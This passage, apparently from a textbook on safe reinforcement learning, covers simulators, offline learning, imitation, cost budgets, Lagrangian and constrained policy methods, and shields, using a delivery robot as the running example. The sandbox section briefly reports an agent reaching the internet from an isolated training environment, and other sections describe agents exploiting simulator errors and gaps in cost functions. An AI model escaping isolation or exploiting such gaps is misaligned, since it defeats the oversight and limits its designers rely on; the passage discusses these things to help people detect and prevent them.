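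Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tested whether training on an easier task first would help a simulated robot learn to reach a small target. They trained a policy on a version with a target of twice the radius. An agent that started from this policy learned the harder task, while agents that started from scratch did not converge within the 200 episodes allowed. Their method also learns a model of the environment from the robot's data and trains the policy in that model, so each trial in the environment can support many in the model.

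In both cases the training still depended on earlier experience. The chess predictor used games that people had already played, and the robot's starting policy came from its own earlier training. This can improve safety, provided the earlier experience was gathered where accidents do no harm.

### From trials to accidents

If each episode has the same probability p of a serious accident, N episodes lead to N × p accidents on average. At one accident per 10,000 episodes, a million episodes lead to an average of 100 accidents, though the actual total would usually fall between 80 and 120.

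The table applies this rate to runs of different lengths. The last column gives the risk per episode, p, at which a run of N episodes would have a 95% chance of no accident, found by solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.95.

| Length of training | Expected accidents at 1 in 10,000 | Risk per episode for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 episodes | 0.02 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 15,000 episodes | 1.5 | 1 in 290,000 |
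| 1 million episodes | 100 | 1 in 19.5 million |
| 44 million episodes | 4,400 | 1 in 860 million |

Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, because an agent that starts with random actions is likely to have more accidents early in training. An accident rate measured on the finished policy will therefore understate the total. The figures in the last column are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 19.5 million, a tester would need about 58 million episodes without an accident, 58 times the length of the training run.

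Time is another obstacle for a physical machine. If the delivery robot's trips last two minutes, one robot needs nearly four years of continuous driving for a million trips and 167 years for 44 million. A fleet could complete the trips sooner, but with the same number of accidents.

### What chess leaves out

AlphaZero's lost games did no damage. After each one, the program reset the board to the starting position and played again, so every mistake was recoverable.

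DeepMind also gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, so when the program simulates a move, it gets exactly the position that would appear on a real board. It never has to try illegal moves to learn that they are forbidden, because the software sets their probability to zero. Nobody can model the delivery robot's floors, brakes and passers-by as precisely.

The number of games AlphaZero played therefore shows how much experience a program can use when failure does no harm. A designer whose agent will act in the physical world has to find a setting where failure does almost no harm, and then has to worry about how much that setting differs from the real world.

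### Simulators

A simulator makes falls harmless, and it can also run faster than real time and in many copies at once. The designer can collect plenty of data on rare dangers by starting episodes with the robot rolling at full speed towards the top step, which would be too risky with a real robot.

The weakness of training in simulation is that the simulator differs from reality. Training can make this problem worse, because the agent learns whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. If a robot's simulated wheels never slip, for example, it may learn to take corners at speeds that would make real wheels slip. More training in the same simulator won't expose the error. It becomes apparent when the real robot earns less reward or has more accidents than the simulated one.

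Wendl and colleagues bound the gap between the simulator and the real system. Let f(s, a) be the next state the real system reaches after action a in state s, apart from random noise, and μ₀(s, a) the next state the simulator predicts. The designer assumes that |f(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a), where u is a known margin. If the margin is wide enough to include the real system, a policy that stays within its safety limit for every system inside the margin will also do so on the real one.

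A common way to train such a policy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training. Wendl and colleagues varied properties such as the length of a pole, the friction under a walking figure and the strength of its joints. They trained their cautious policies with SPiDR, a 2025 method that adds a penalty wherever the varied simulators predict different outcomes. The policy therefore tends to avoid actions whose results depend on details the designer is unsure about.

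Randomisation protects only against the variations the designer thought of. Suppose the simulated delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s and its braking deceleration varies between 0.5 and 1.2 m/s². A policy that brakes 2.25 metres before the stairs is safe throughout that range. If a spill reduces the deceleration to 0.3 m/s², the robot needs 3.75 metres to stop and goes over the edge. The designer could widen the range, but the robot would then brake early on every trip, even on a dry floor.

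### Recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a log of past actions and their results and takes no new actions, so training causes no new accidents. Because the log comes from the real system, it includes the effects of slipping wheels and worn brakes, which a simulator may leave out.

The log covers only what earlier drivers or policies did. For any other action, the agent has to extrapolate, and choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten unrecorded routes all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, so the agent picks a route it wrongly rates as good. An agent that could try the route would soon correct the mistake, but an offline agent keeps its estimate until somebody deploys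 it.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of an action, or raises its estimated cost, when the data contain little information about it. Wendl and colleagues used this approach on a log of 2 million steps from a simulated navigation task. The resulting policy stayed within its safety limit and performed reasonably well, though later online training improved it considerably. But a policy that avoids everything unfamiliar stays close to what earlier drivers did, even when they drove badly.

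An offline policy's failures are hard to detect in advance. Testing the policy on held-out parts of its training log reveals little about situations that appear nowhere in the log. Disagreement between several models trained on the log is a useful warning, but the models can all be wrong in the same way.

### Imitation of experts

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy what experts did in recorded situations. The designer needs no reward function, and the agent doesn't have to repeat the mistakes experts made while learning. The method suits chess because millions of games by strong players are available.

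Rajendran and colleagues point out that imitation is brittle when an agent meets situations that differ from those in its training data. A small error can put the agent in such a situation. For example, an expert who always turns well before the stairs leaves no recording of how to recover at the top step. Suppose a policy errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations, but its first error takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it errs on every step after that. Over 100 steps, it would make about 37 errors on average, compared with 1 if it recovered after each error.

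A policy with this failure agrees well with the expert on recorded situations but does poorly when it acts for itself. Even after the extra games against Stockfish, Rajendran and colleagues' predictor blundered often when it always played its top-rated move. About 26% of its moves lost at least 100 centipawns, roughly the value of a pawn, compared with 37% for a player choosing legal moves at random. The small network and modest amount of data probably explain part of this, so the result doesn't show how well imitation could do at its best. To reduce the errors, the researchers added a second model that predicts blunders.

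### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a program can act without affecting anything outside. It suits agents that work with software. An agent can delete files, crash a server or send a payment to a test account, and the designer then restores the original state. Unlike most simulators, a sandbox can run the same operating system and programs that the agent will work with once deployed, so training conditions differ less from real ones.

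Exploratory actions may have real consequences if the training environment is not fully isolated. Exploration is well suited to finding gaps in the isolation because it involves trying things that nobody planned for. An agent that finds a gap once in a million episodes would find it about 44 times in a training run as long as AlphaZero's. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to have no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

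A broken sandbox may not affect the agent's reward, so a designer who watches only the training scores can miss it. The designer also needs a separate record of what crosses the sandbox boundary and an alarm that stops the run automatically. Tighter isolation makes escape less likely, but an agent trained without live websites or real users will first have to deal with them after training.

### Taking a cautious policy onto a real race car

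Most physical agents eventually have to leave the simulator. Wendl and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). The designer first trains a policy in a simulator or on recorded data and makes it conservative enough to be safe despite its errors. A second policy then explores the real system, with the first as a fallback to keep it safe.

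Here, a cost function c assigns a number to each undesirable event, such as hitting an obstacle, and the agent counts as safe if the expected total discounted cost of an episode is at most a budget d. The agent also learns a model of the environment, using several neural networks that each predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, the agent treats the model as uncertain.

At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action, and the algorithm adds up two amounts:

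- the discounted cost so far in the episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy, with an extra charge for the model's uncertainty

If the sum is below d, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5 and has used up 3. It proposes a shortcut with an estimated further cost of 1.2 and an uncertainty charge of 1.1. The total would be 5.3, which is over budget, so the fallback drives the robot along the usual route. After more trips through nearby corridors, the uncertainty charge for the shortcut drops to 0.4. The total would now be 4.6, so the robot may try it. The robot may therefore do more as its model improves.

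The exploring policy learns mostly inside the model, where dangerous actions do no harm. An imagined episode ends when the fallback would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can do better on its own. It also receives a bonus, much like the one in R-max, for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

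Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ, the agent stays within its budget in every training episode. The proof requires the fallback to be safe from the start and the model's uncertainty estimates to cover its true errors. It also assumes that the environment changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast, and that the random disturbances follow a normal distribution. The delivery robot's staircase again fits the smoothness assumption poorly.

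They also prove a bound on total regret over N episodes, of order Γ^(7/2)√N. Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the environment from N episodes, and it grows with N. For the bound to imply that the average loss shrinks to zero, Γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7). Very smooth systems can meet this condition, but it is demanding for rougher ones.

#### Tests in simulation

The experiments began with five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car around obstacles. Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback on one version of the physics and then continued training on another. In the race car task, for example, the first version ignored the interaction between tyres and ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard algorithms that do not guarantee safety during training.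 All four started from the same policy.

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it did at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. It was also safe on a version of the cart task in which the agent saw only small greyscale images. Wendl and colleagues then added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to the agent's actions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The disturbances broke the proof's assumptions, but the agent still stayed within its budget.

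Other tests removed or changed parts of the method. Without the early endings in the imagined episodes, the agent kept running up high costs on the cart and race car tasks. When the fallback was a hand-written rule that braked the robot, training stayed within the budget but went more slowly, because braking kept the robot safe without moving it closer to its target. A larger penalty for uncertainty made the agent keep to its budget more reliably but perform less well.

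These tests support the method, but in all of them the "real" system was another simulator. The researchers chose how much the two simulators differed, so they could make sure the fallback was cautious enough for that difference. A designer with a new robot doesn't know beforehand how much it differs from its simulator.

#### Tests on the car

The real car was a fast, remote-controlled model that received new commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked its position. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the original policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

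In a second version, they trained the fallback on 25,000 steps of recorded data, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while keeping to its budget. But the simulator-trained policy had driven the car during those ten minutes, so this version still needed a safe driver at the beginning.

The car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the budget, because the cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy. Halving the speed cut the cost to a quarter. Leaving the driving area also had a cost. This scoring is reasonable for a model car that can survive a bump, but poor for a delivery robot beside a staircase, where even a slow roll over the edge ends in a fall.

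Wendl and colleagues list two problems they leave open. Their method restarts the agent after every episode, so it does not cover an agent that has to learn in one continuous run. The budget applies to an episode's expected total cost, so a designer who needs the robot to stay out of a particular place, such as the last two metres before the top step, would have to state that limit separately.

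## Writing safety limits by hand as penalties and cost budgets

To keep the delivery robot at least two metres from the top step, or to limit how often it falls, the designer has to state the limit in a form a training algorithm can use. A handcrafted constraint is a safety limit written by a person rather than learned from data. The simplest kind is a penalty, a number the designer subtracts from the reward whenever something bad happens.

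### Penalties in the reward

Suppose a shortcut gains the robot 1 point per trip and causes an accident on 1 trip in 1,000. If each accident carries a penalty of P points, the shortcut is worth 1 − P/1,000 points per trip on average, so it is still worth taking if the penalty is below 1,000 points.

A designer who knew the accident rate could calculate the penalty, but usually nobody knows the rate before training. A penalty that is right for one shortcut may also be wrong for another, because it sets how many points the robot loses per accident but doesn't limit the number of accidents. With P = 1,100, the robot avoids this shortcut but takes one that gains 1 point with a 1 in 2,000 risk of an accident, which leads to about 500 accidents in a million trips.

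A very large penalty can stop the robot from learning. Suppose that early in training it reaches a desk on 1 trip in 50 and falls on 1 trip in 20. With a penalty of 100, and ignoring points lost for time, a trip averages 10/50 − 100/20 = −4.8 points. Staying in the mail room is worth 0, so the robot learns to stay there, gets no more practice at steering and never becomes safer. It keeps driving only if the penalty is below 4. Once trained, it avoids the first shortcut only if the penalty is above 1,000, so no fixed penalty works both early in training and afterward.

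Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found both failures within a narrow range of penalty weights in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but required it to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but incurred very high costs for leaving the zone. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

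*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) points out that a designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The designer has to train an agent and watch it to find out, which risks accidents if the agent is a physical robot.

Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't protect the robot at the start, because its first fall is just as likely with a penalty of 1,000 as with a penalty of 1. Ray and colleagues add that standard algorithms without a store of past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

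### Cost budgets

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer takes harm out of the reward and limits it separately, using a cost function c(s, a) that might be 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. The policy π then has two expected totals:

- J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)], the expected discounted reward
- J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)], the expected discounted cost

The task is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget. Ignoring discounting, a designer who will accept one fall per thousand trips sets d = 0.001 and doesn't have to decide how many deliveries a fall is worth. A task can also have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

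The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the usual route earns 8 points with no risk, the shortcut earns 9 with a 0.001 chance of a fall, and the budget allows an average chance of 0.0004 per trip. Always taking the shortcut would exceed the budget, so the best policy takes it at random on 40% of trips and earns 8.4 points on average. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the general result to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, who proved that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may be random.

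The example also shows that an agent will usually use its whole cost budget if more cost brings more reward. The trained robot is therefore likely to cause about as much harm as d allows, so the designer should set d at a level they would accept on a normal day.

If the designer knows every transition probability and the task is small, a computer can solve the CMDP exactly. The unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the robot spends taking action a in state s. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these unknowns, and a set of linear equations makes the time spent in each state match the transitions that lead there. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The delivery robot's designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, so the training algorithm has to work from measured rewards and costs.

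### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method goes back to a penalty but adjusts it during training. It combines the reward and the budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, acts as a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the one that maximises the ordinary reward r − λc. Training alternates between the policy and the price:

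1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost, J_c.
2. Update the price with λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size. The price rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under.
3. Train the policy for a while on r − λc, then return to the first step.

Suppose the robot's cost is the number of seconds per trip it spends within two metres of the stairs. The budget is 10, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. For simplicity, suppose each of those seconds is worth 1 point to the robot and each round of training changes its cost by 5(1 − λ). The cost then rises while λ is below 1 and falls while λ is above 1.

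| Round | Measured cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 1.72 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0 |

In round 2 the robot uses exactly its budget, but λ is still 0 because it rises only after the measured cost exceeds the budget. The policy therefore keeps moving towards the stairs and stays over budget for four rounds while λ rises. By round 6, λ is about twice as large as it needs to be, so the cost drops far below the budget and the robot earns less reward than the budget allows. In round 11 the robot is over budget again, with a cost of 11.4.

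The average over the ten rounds is 9.4, which is within the budget. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) note in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* that many theoretical guarantees for CMDP algorithms limit only this kind of average, so individual policies can still exceed the budget.

A similar overshoot can happen late in training when a robot learns a new skill. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a Lagrangian method, and it stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply. Running made entering the forbidden area more rewarding, so the penalty needed to keep the robot within its limit rose faster than λ could. When they started λ at 1,000 with a simpler robot, that robot stayed within its limit but earned much less reward.

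Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduces these swings with a technique from control engineering. The ordinary update sets λ by adding up past excesses. Achiam adds one term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the worked example, including 0.1 × (J_c − d) in λ for the present excess lowers the peak cost from 17.5 to 15 and brings the cost back to 10 by round 6. The robot still exceeds its limit for three rounds, because this term also reacts only once the cost is too high. The rate-of-change term can raise λ earlier, while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

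### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates the penalty weight from scratch at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and whose estimated cost is within the budget.

CPO makes its estimates from episodes run with the current policy, π_k. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra cost to expect from taking action a in state s and then following π_k, compared with following π_k from the start. The next policy π must meet two conditions:

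- J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, where the average is over the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would take there
- D(π, π_k) ≤ δ, where D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ

The policies that meet the second condition form the trust region. CPO needs this condition because a very different policy would visit states about which the recorded episodes contain little information.

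Suppose the robot's cost is 8, its budget is 10, and the change that gains the most reward would add 3 to the cost. CPO instead picks a change that adds at most 2. If an estimation error takes the cost to 12 and no nearby policy would bring it back to 10, the next update ignores reward and only cuts the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that, before further approximations, the cost after an update exceeds the budget d by at most √(2δ)γε_c/(1 − γ)², where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, that limit is about 140. This is a weak guarantee for a budget of 10, although the real excess may be far smaller. They also derive an update that would never exceed the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

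In simulation, CPO kept approximately to its budget on all the tasks tested, while the Lagrangian method often went above or below it. Ray and colleagues later found the opposite on the harder robot tasks of their Safety Gym benchmark, where CPO missed its budget on nearly all the tasks and Lagrangian methods mostly kept to theirs. They suspected approximation errors in CPO. However, they had left out a learned prediction of unsafe states that the 2017 version added to the cost as a safety margin, so the two studies tested slightly different versions of CPO.

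*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) presents a simpler successor to CPO. The method first calculates the best update, regardless of whether the neural network can represent it, then fits the network to that update as closely as possible. The paper reports better performance than CPO, but this method also keeps within the budget only approximately.

### Keeping every policy within the budget

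Ni and Kamgarpour aim for a stronger result, in which every policy used during training meets the budget. Their algorithm maximises

J_r(π) + β log(d − J_c(π)),

where β is a small positive weight and d − J_c(π) is the unused part of the budget. As the unused part shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which creates a barrier at the limit.

Near any given policy, the barrier has the same effect as a Lagrange multiplier of β/(d − J_c). With β = 1, the multiplier is 0.1 when 10 units of budget are left, 1 when one unit is left and 10 when a tenth of a unit is left. It therefore rises before the policy reaches the limit, whereas λ in the worked example rose afterwards.

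A long training step could still jump over the barrier. To prevent this, the algorithm makes a cautiously low estimate of the unused budget from a batch of episodes and takes shorter steps as that estimate shrinks. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already applied the same approach, with a learned model of the environment, to simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles.

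Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy stays within the budget and the last one is close to the best. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The designer starts with a policy that is already within the budget by a known margin.
- Whenever a policy is close to a limit, some small change moves it away again. Without this, policies can get so close to the limit that measuring the remaining margin takes an enormous number of episodes.
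- The policy stays random enough to keep exploring. Common types of policy lose this property as they settle on one action per state, unless the designer restricts them.
- The neural network, or other form of policy, can represent good behaviour well enough. Any shortfall remains in the final result.

The algorithm also needs more samples, on the order of ε⁻⁶ to get within ε of the best reward, compared with ε⁻⁴ for a method that only guarantees no violation on average. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 instead of 16. For a task with one constraint, the full bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10²² at γ = 0.9. The bound shows how the requirement grows, but it is useless for estimating training time.

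Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a small grid world, where it stayed within the limit. Two other methods also stayed within it, but only after the researchers had tuned their step sizes by hand. On a physical robot, that tuning could break the limit.

### How a budget of 10 allows a cost of 1,000

Everything so far has concerned expected cost. Suppose the cost is damage in dollars. One robot scuffs its paint ten times on every trip, doing $1 of damage each time. Another does no damage on 99 trips, then $1,000 of damage in a crash on the hundredth. Both average $10 per trip, so both meet a budget of $10.

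The designer can tell them apart with a different form of constraint:

| Form of limit | Condition | Ten scuffs every trip | One crash in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The average trip costs at most $10 | $10: met | $10: met |
| Probability of violation | At most 0.1% of trips cost $50 or more | 0%: met | 1%: broken |
| Worst-case tail | The worst 5% of trips cost at most $50 on average | $10: met | $200: broken |
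| Every step | No step ever costs more than $5 | $1: met | $1,000: broken |

If C is the total cost of an episode, the first two conditions are E[C] ≤ d and P(C ≥ k) ≤ p. The average over the worst cases is called the conditional value at risk. The last condition is c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ at every step t, with probability 1.

A limit on the probability of a violation doesn't account for its severity, so a trip that costs $50,000 counts the same as one that costs $50. A limit on the worst 5% of trips does account for severity, but only 5 trips in every 100 contribute to the estimate. A limit on each step doesn't cap the total, so 1,000 steps at $4 each satisfy it but cost $4,000.

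A designer can also cap the actual total cost of every episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is equivalent to a limit on each step that changes as the agent uses up its budget. If damage is capped at $10 per trip and the robot has already done $7 of damage, the next step may do at most $3 more. The robot's state therefore has to include the remaining budget.

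Algorithms rarely work directly with the probability of entering an unsafe area. A common substitute is the sum of the probabilities of being there at each step, which is never lower than the true probability but can be much higher. If a robot enters the area on 1 trip in 100 and stays for ten steps, the true probability is 0.01 but the sum is 0.1. A limit of 0.05 on the sum would reject this policy, even though the true probability is only a fifth of what the designer meant to allow.

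### Errors in the cost function

Every form of limit depends on a cost function written by a designer, who may leave out a hazard. If only the stairs have a cost, training may send the robot along another corridor, past a glass cabinet that it sometimes hits. The measured cost is zero, so this behavior counts as perfectly safe under the CMDP. An algorithm that is better at finding reward is also more likely to find such gaps.

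A cost can also be a poor proxy for the harm. The worked example added a cost of 1 for each second the robot spent within two metres of the stairs. If the robot has to cross four metres of this zone, the total is 8 at half a metre per second but only 2 at two metres per second, so the limit encourages it to speed past the stairs. A better cost would compare the robot's stopping distance with its distance from the top step, but the designer would then have to know how well the robot brakes on a wet floor.

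Combining different harms in one budget hides which ones occurred. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each step with any unsafe interaction added a cost of 1, and a single budget of 25 per episode covered all types of harm. An agent could enter dangerous areas more often and still stay within the budget by touching fragile objects less often. Separate budgets prevent this, but the designer then has to choose a limit for each harm.

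Some limits are too strict to allow useful work. If the robot may never enter the last two metres before the top step, it can't deliver to a desk there. Moldovan and Abbeel require that an agent always be able to return. Ray and colleagues object that this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A robot that hands over a parcel, for example, may have no way to get it back.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

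Ray and colleagues describe, and then answer, a general objection based on these errors. Reinforcement learning already suffers from reward functions that look correct but lead to harmful behaviour. A CMDP also needs a cost function, and mistakes in either function can make the agent unsafe. On this view, constraints only move the specification problem from one function to another. Many safety researchers therefore prefer to learn what people want from human judgements instead of writing the rules by hand.

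Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, since a method that learns a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. For example, a robot switched to assembling a different product may need a new reward, but it can keep the same cost for hitting a person.

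That reply is plausible, but their experiments used hand-written costs throughout and didn't test it. They recommended future research on transfer between tasks. A cost may also transfer less well than the example suggests. A rule against touching people would suit a delivery robot but would stop a nursing robot from helping a patient out of bed.

The objection is right about hazards that nobody listed, because a budget can't limit a cost the designer never defined. But constraints do solve the problem of choosing a penalty. A designer can set a limit of one fall per thousand trips without knowing what the shortcut is worth to the robot, and can later compare that limit with the actual fall rate. With a penalty of 1,100, the number of falls depends on which shortcuts the building contains.

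### When to choose each form

A fixed penalty makes sense if the harm has a known price and training happens in a simulator. If an accident costs the owner $1,000 in repairs and nothing else, subtracting $1,000 from the reward makes it reflect exactly what the owner cares about.

A limit on the expected total suits harm that is small, frequent and repairable, such as scuffed paint or brake wear. It also has the widest choice of ready-made software. A Lagrangian method is a reasonable first choice in a simulator, where exceeding the budget does no damage. For training on the real machine, the log-barrier method is better if a safe starting policy exists and the designer can run the extra episodes it needs.

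When rare accidents vary greatly in severity, as collisions at different speeds do, the worst-case tail is more informative than the average. For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as losing the only robot, a limit on its probability is easier to interpret. Estimating either one takes a lot of data when the event is rare, so both are most practical with a good simulator or a large log.

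An every-step limit is appropriate when crossing a line even once is unacceptable. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a drone that could hit the ground if it flies too low or enter forbidden airspace if it flies too high. According to the survey of constraint formulations, such strict limits usually reduce the reward. Algorithms that guarantee safety during training still typically use them, partly because they are easier to handle than a limit on the total over a whole episode. Every-step limits also require the agent, or a separate component called a shield, to judge each action before it is carried out.

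## Blocking unsafe actions before they are carried out

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. The delivery robot can then train with an ordinary learning algorithm while a separate component keeps it off the stairs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before training begins, using a safety rule and a model of the parts of the environment that matter to that rule. The shield has to look further ahead than the next move. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

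### Stopping before a ledge

Suppose a vehicle moves along a row of cells and has d free cells left before a ledge. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The safety rule is that it must never go over the ledge.

If the vehicle chooses speed v, it moves v cells now. Even with full braking, it then moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. It needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 cells to stop, so speed v is safe only if v(v + 1)/2 ≤ d. The table shows the choices for a vehicle with d = 8 free cells and a current speed of 3.

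| Chosen speed | Free cells after this step | Cells needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Allow |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Allow |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | Block |

Checking only the next step would allow speed 4, because the vehicle would still have 4 cells in front of it. But it can slow only to speed 3 on the following step, which leaves 1 cell, and to speed 2 on the step after that, which takes it over the ledge.

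Most tasks have no such formula, so a computer works backwards from the accidents. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, describe the standard method:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule, such as being over the ledge.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does.
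3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

For the vehicle, the first pass marks the state with 1 free cell and speed 3, and the second marks the state with 4 free cells and speed 4. Hans and colleagues called these supercritical states. From any unmarked state, the agent can follow the rule forever.

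This method treats the environment as an opponent. Suppose the floor is slippery and may carry a moving vehicle one extra cell on any step. The shield must allow for a skid on every step, so stopping from speed v takes v more cells, or v(v + 3)/2 in total. Speed 3 now needs 9 cells and speed 2 needs 5. With 8 free cells, the shield forces the vehicle to slow to speed 2, even if skids are rare.

A rule can also depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the tank's inlet valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and possibly nothing flows out, so the tank can gain 6 litres in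 three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield has to track both the water level and the time since the valve last moved, so the model needed 602 states. A desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In the ledge example, it can offer the agent only speeds 2 and 3, which is called pre-shielding or action masking. Or it can let the agent choose any speed and replace speed 4 with speed 3 if the agent picks it, which is called post-shielding.

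Könighofer and colleagues note that masking is simple to add to algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and that it leaves the final choice to the learner. Replacement works with almost any algorithm, and even with a finished policy, which doesn't need any information about the shield.

Replacement makes learning harder, though, because the agent proposes one action and sees the result of another. Suppose the vehicle proposes speed 4, the shield substitutes speed 3, and the vehicle earns 3 points. The designer can handle this in several ways:

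- **Credit the points to speed 3.** Könighofer and colleagues recommend this, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice for the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values. The agent learns the true value of speed 3 but learns nothing about speed 4, so it may go on proposing it.
- **Credit the points to speed 4 as well.** The agent then learns that proposing 4 is as good as proposing 3. This is true while the shield is running but disastrously false without it.
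- **Penalise speed 4.** The agent can learn to avoid it without ever falling. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the agents that received such penalties settled on routes that were longer than necessary.

Only one agent found the best route in that grid world. It received no penalties and proposed three actions at a time, ranked by preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one. This kept the replacement close to the agent's first choice, and the agent could update its estimates for several actions at once.

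The shield normally has to stay on after training. An agent that learned with a mask has never tried speed 4 with 8 free cells, so it has no evidence that this is unsafe. Adding penalties doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action either.

An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges to the best policy that a fixed shield allows, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This holds only if the agent can observe everything the shield's decisions depend on, such as the time since the valve last moved.

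Shielded agents often learn faster because they spend no time on accidents. In a 2025 demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone, which the shield assumed was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. However, Alshiekh and colleagues found no change in performance on the video game *Seaquest*, and the 2025 review warns that shielding can slow learning if experience of unsafe states would have helped the agent generalise.

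### Shields that allow a small risk

A drone can't rule out every collision, since another aircraft might behave very erratically. A shield that insisted on zero risk could keep it on the ground. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of each action and allows those below a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

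risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after this action.

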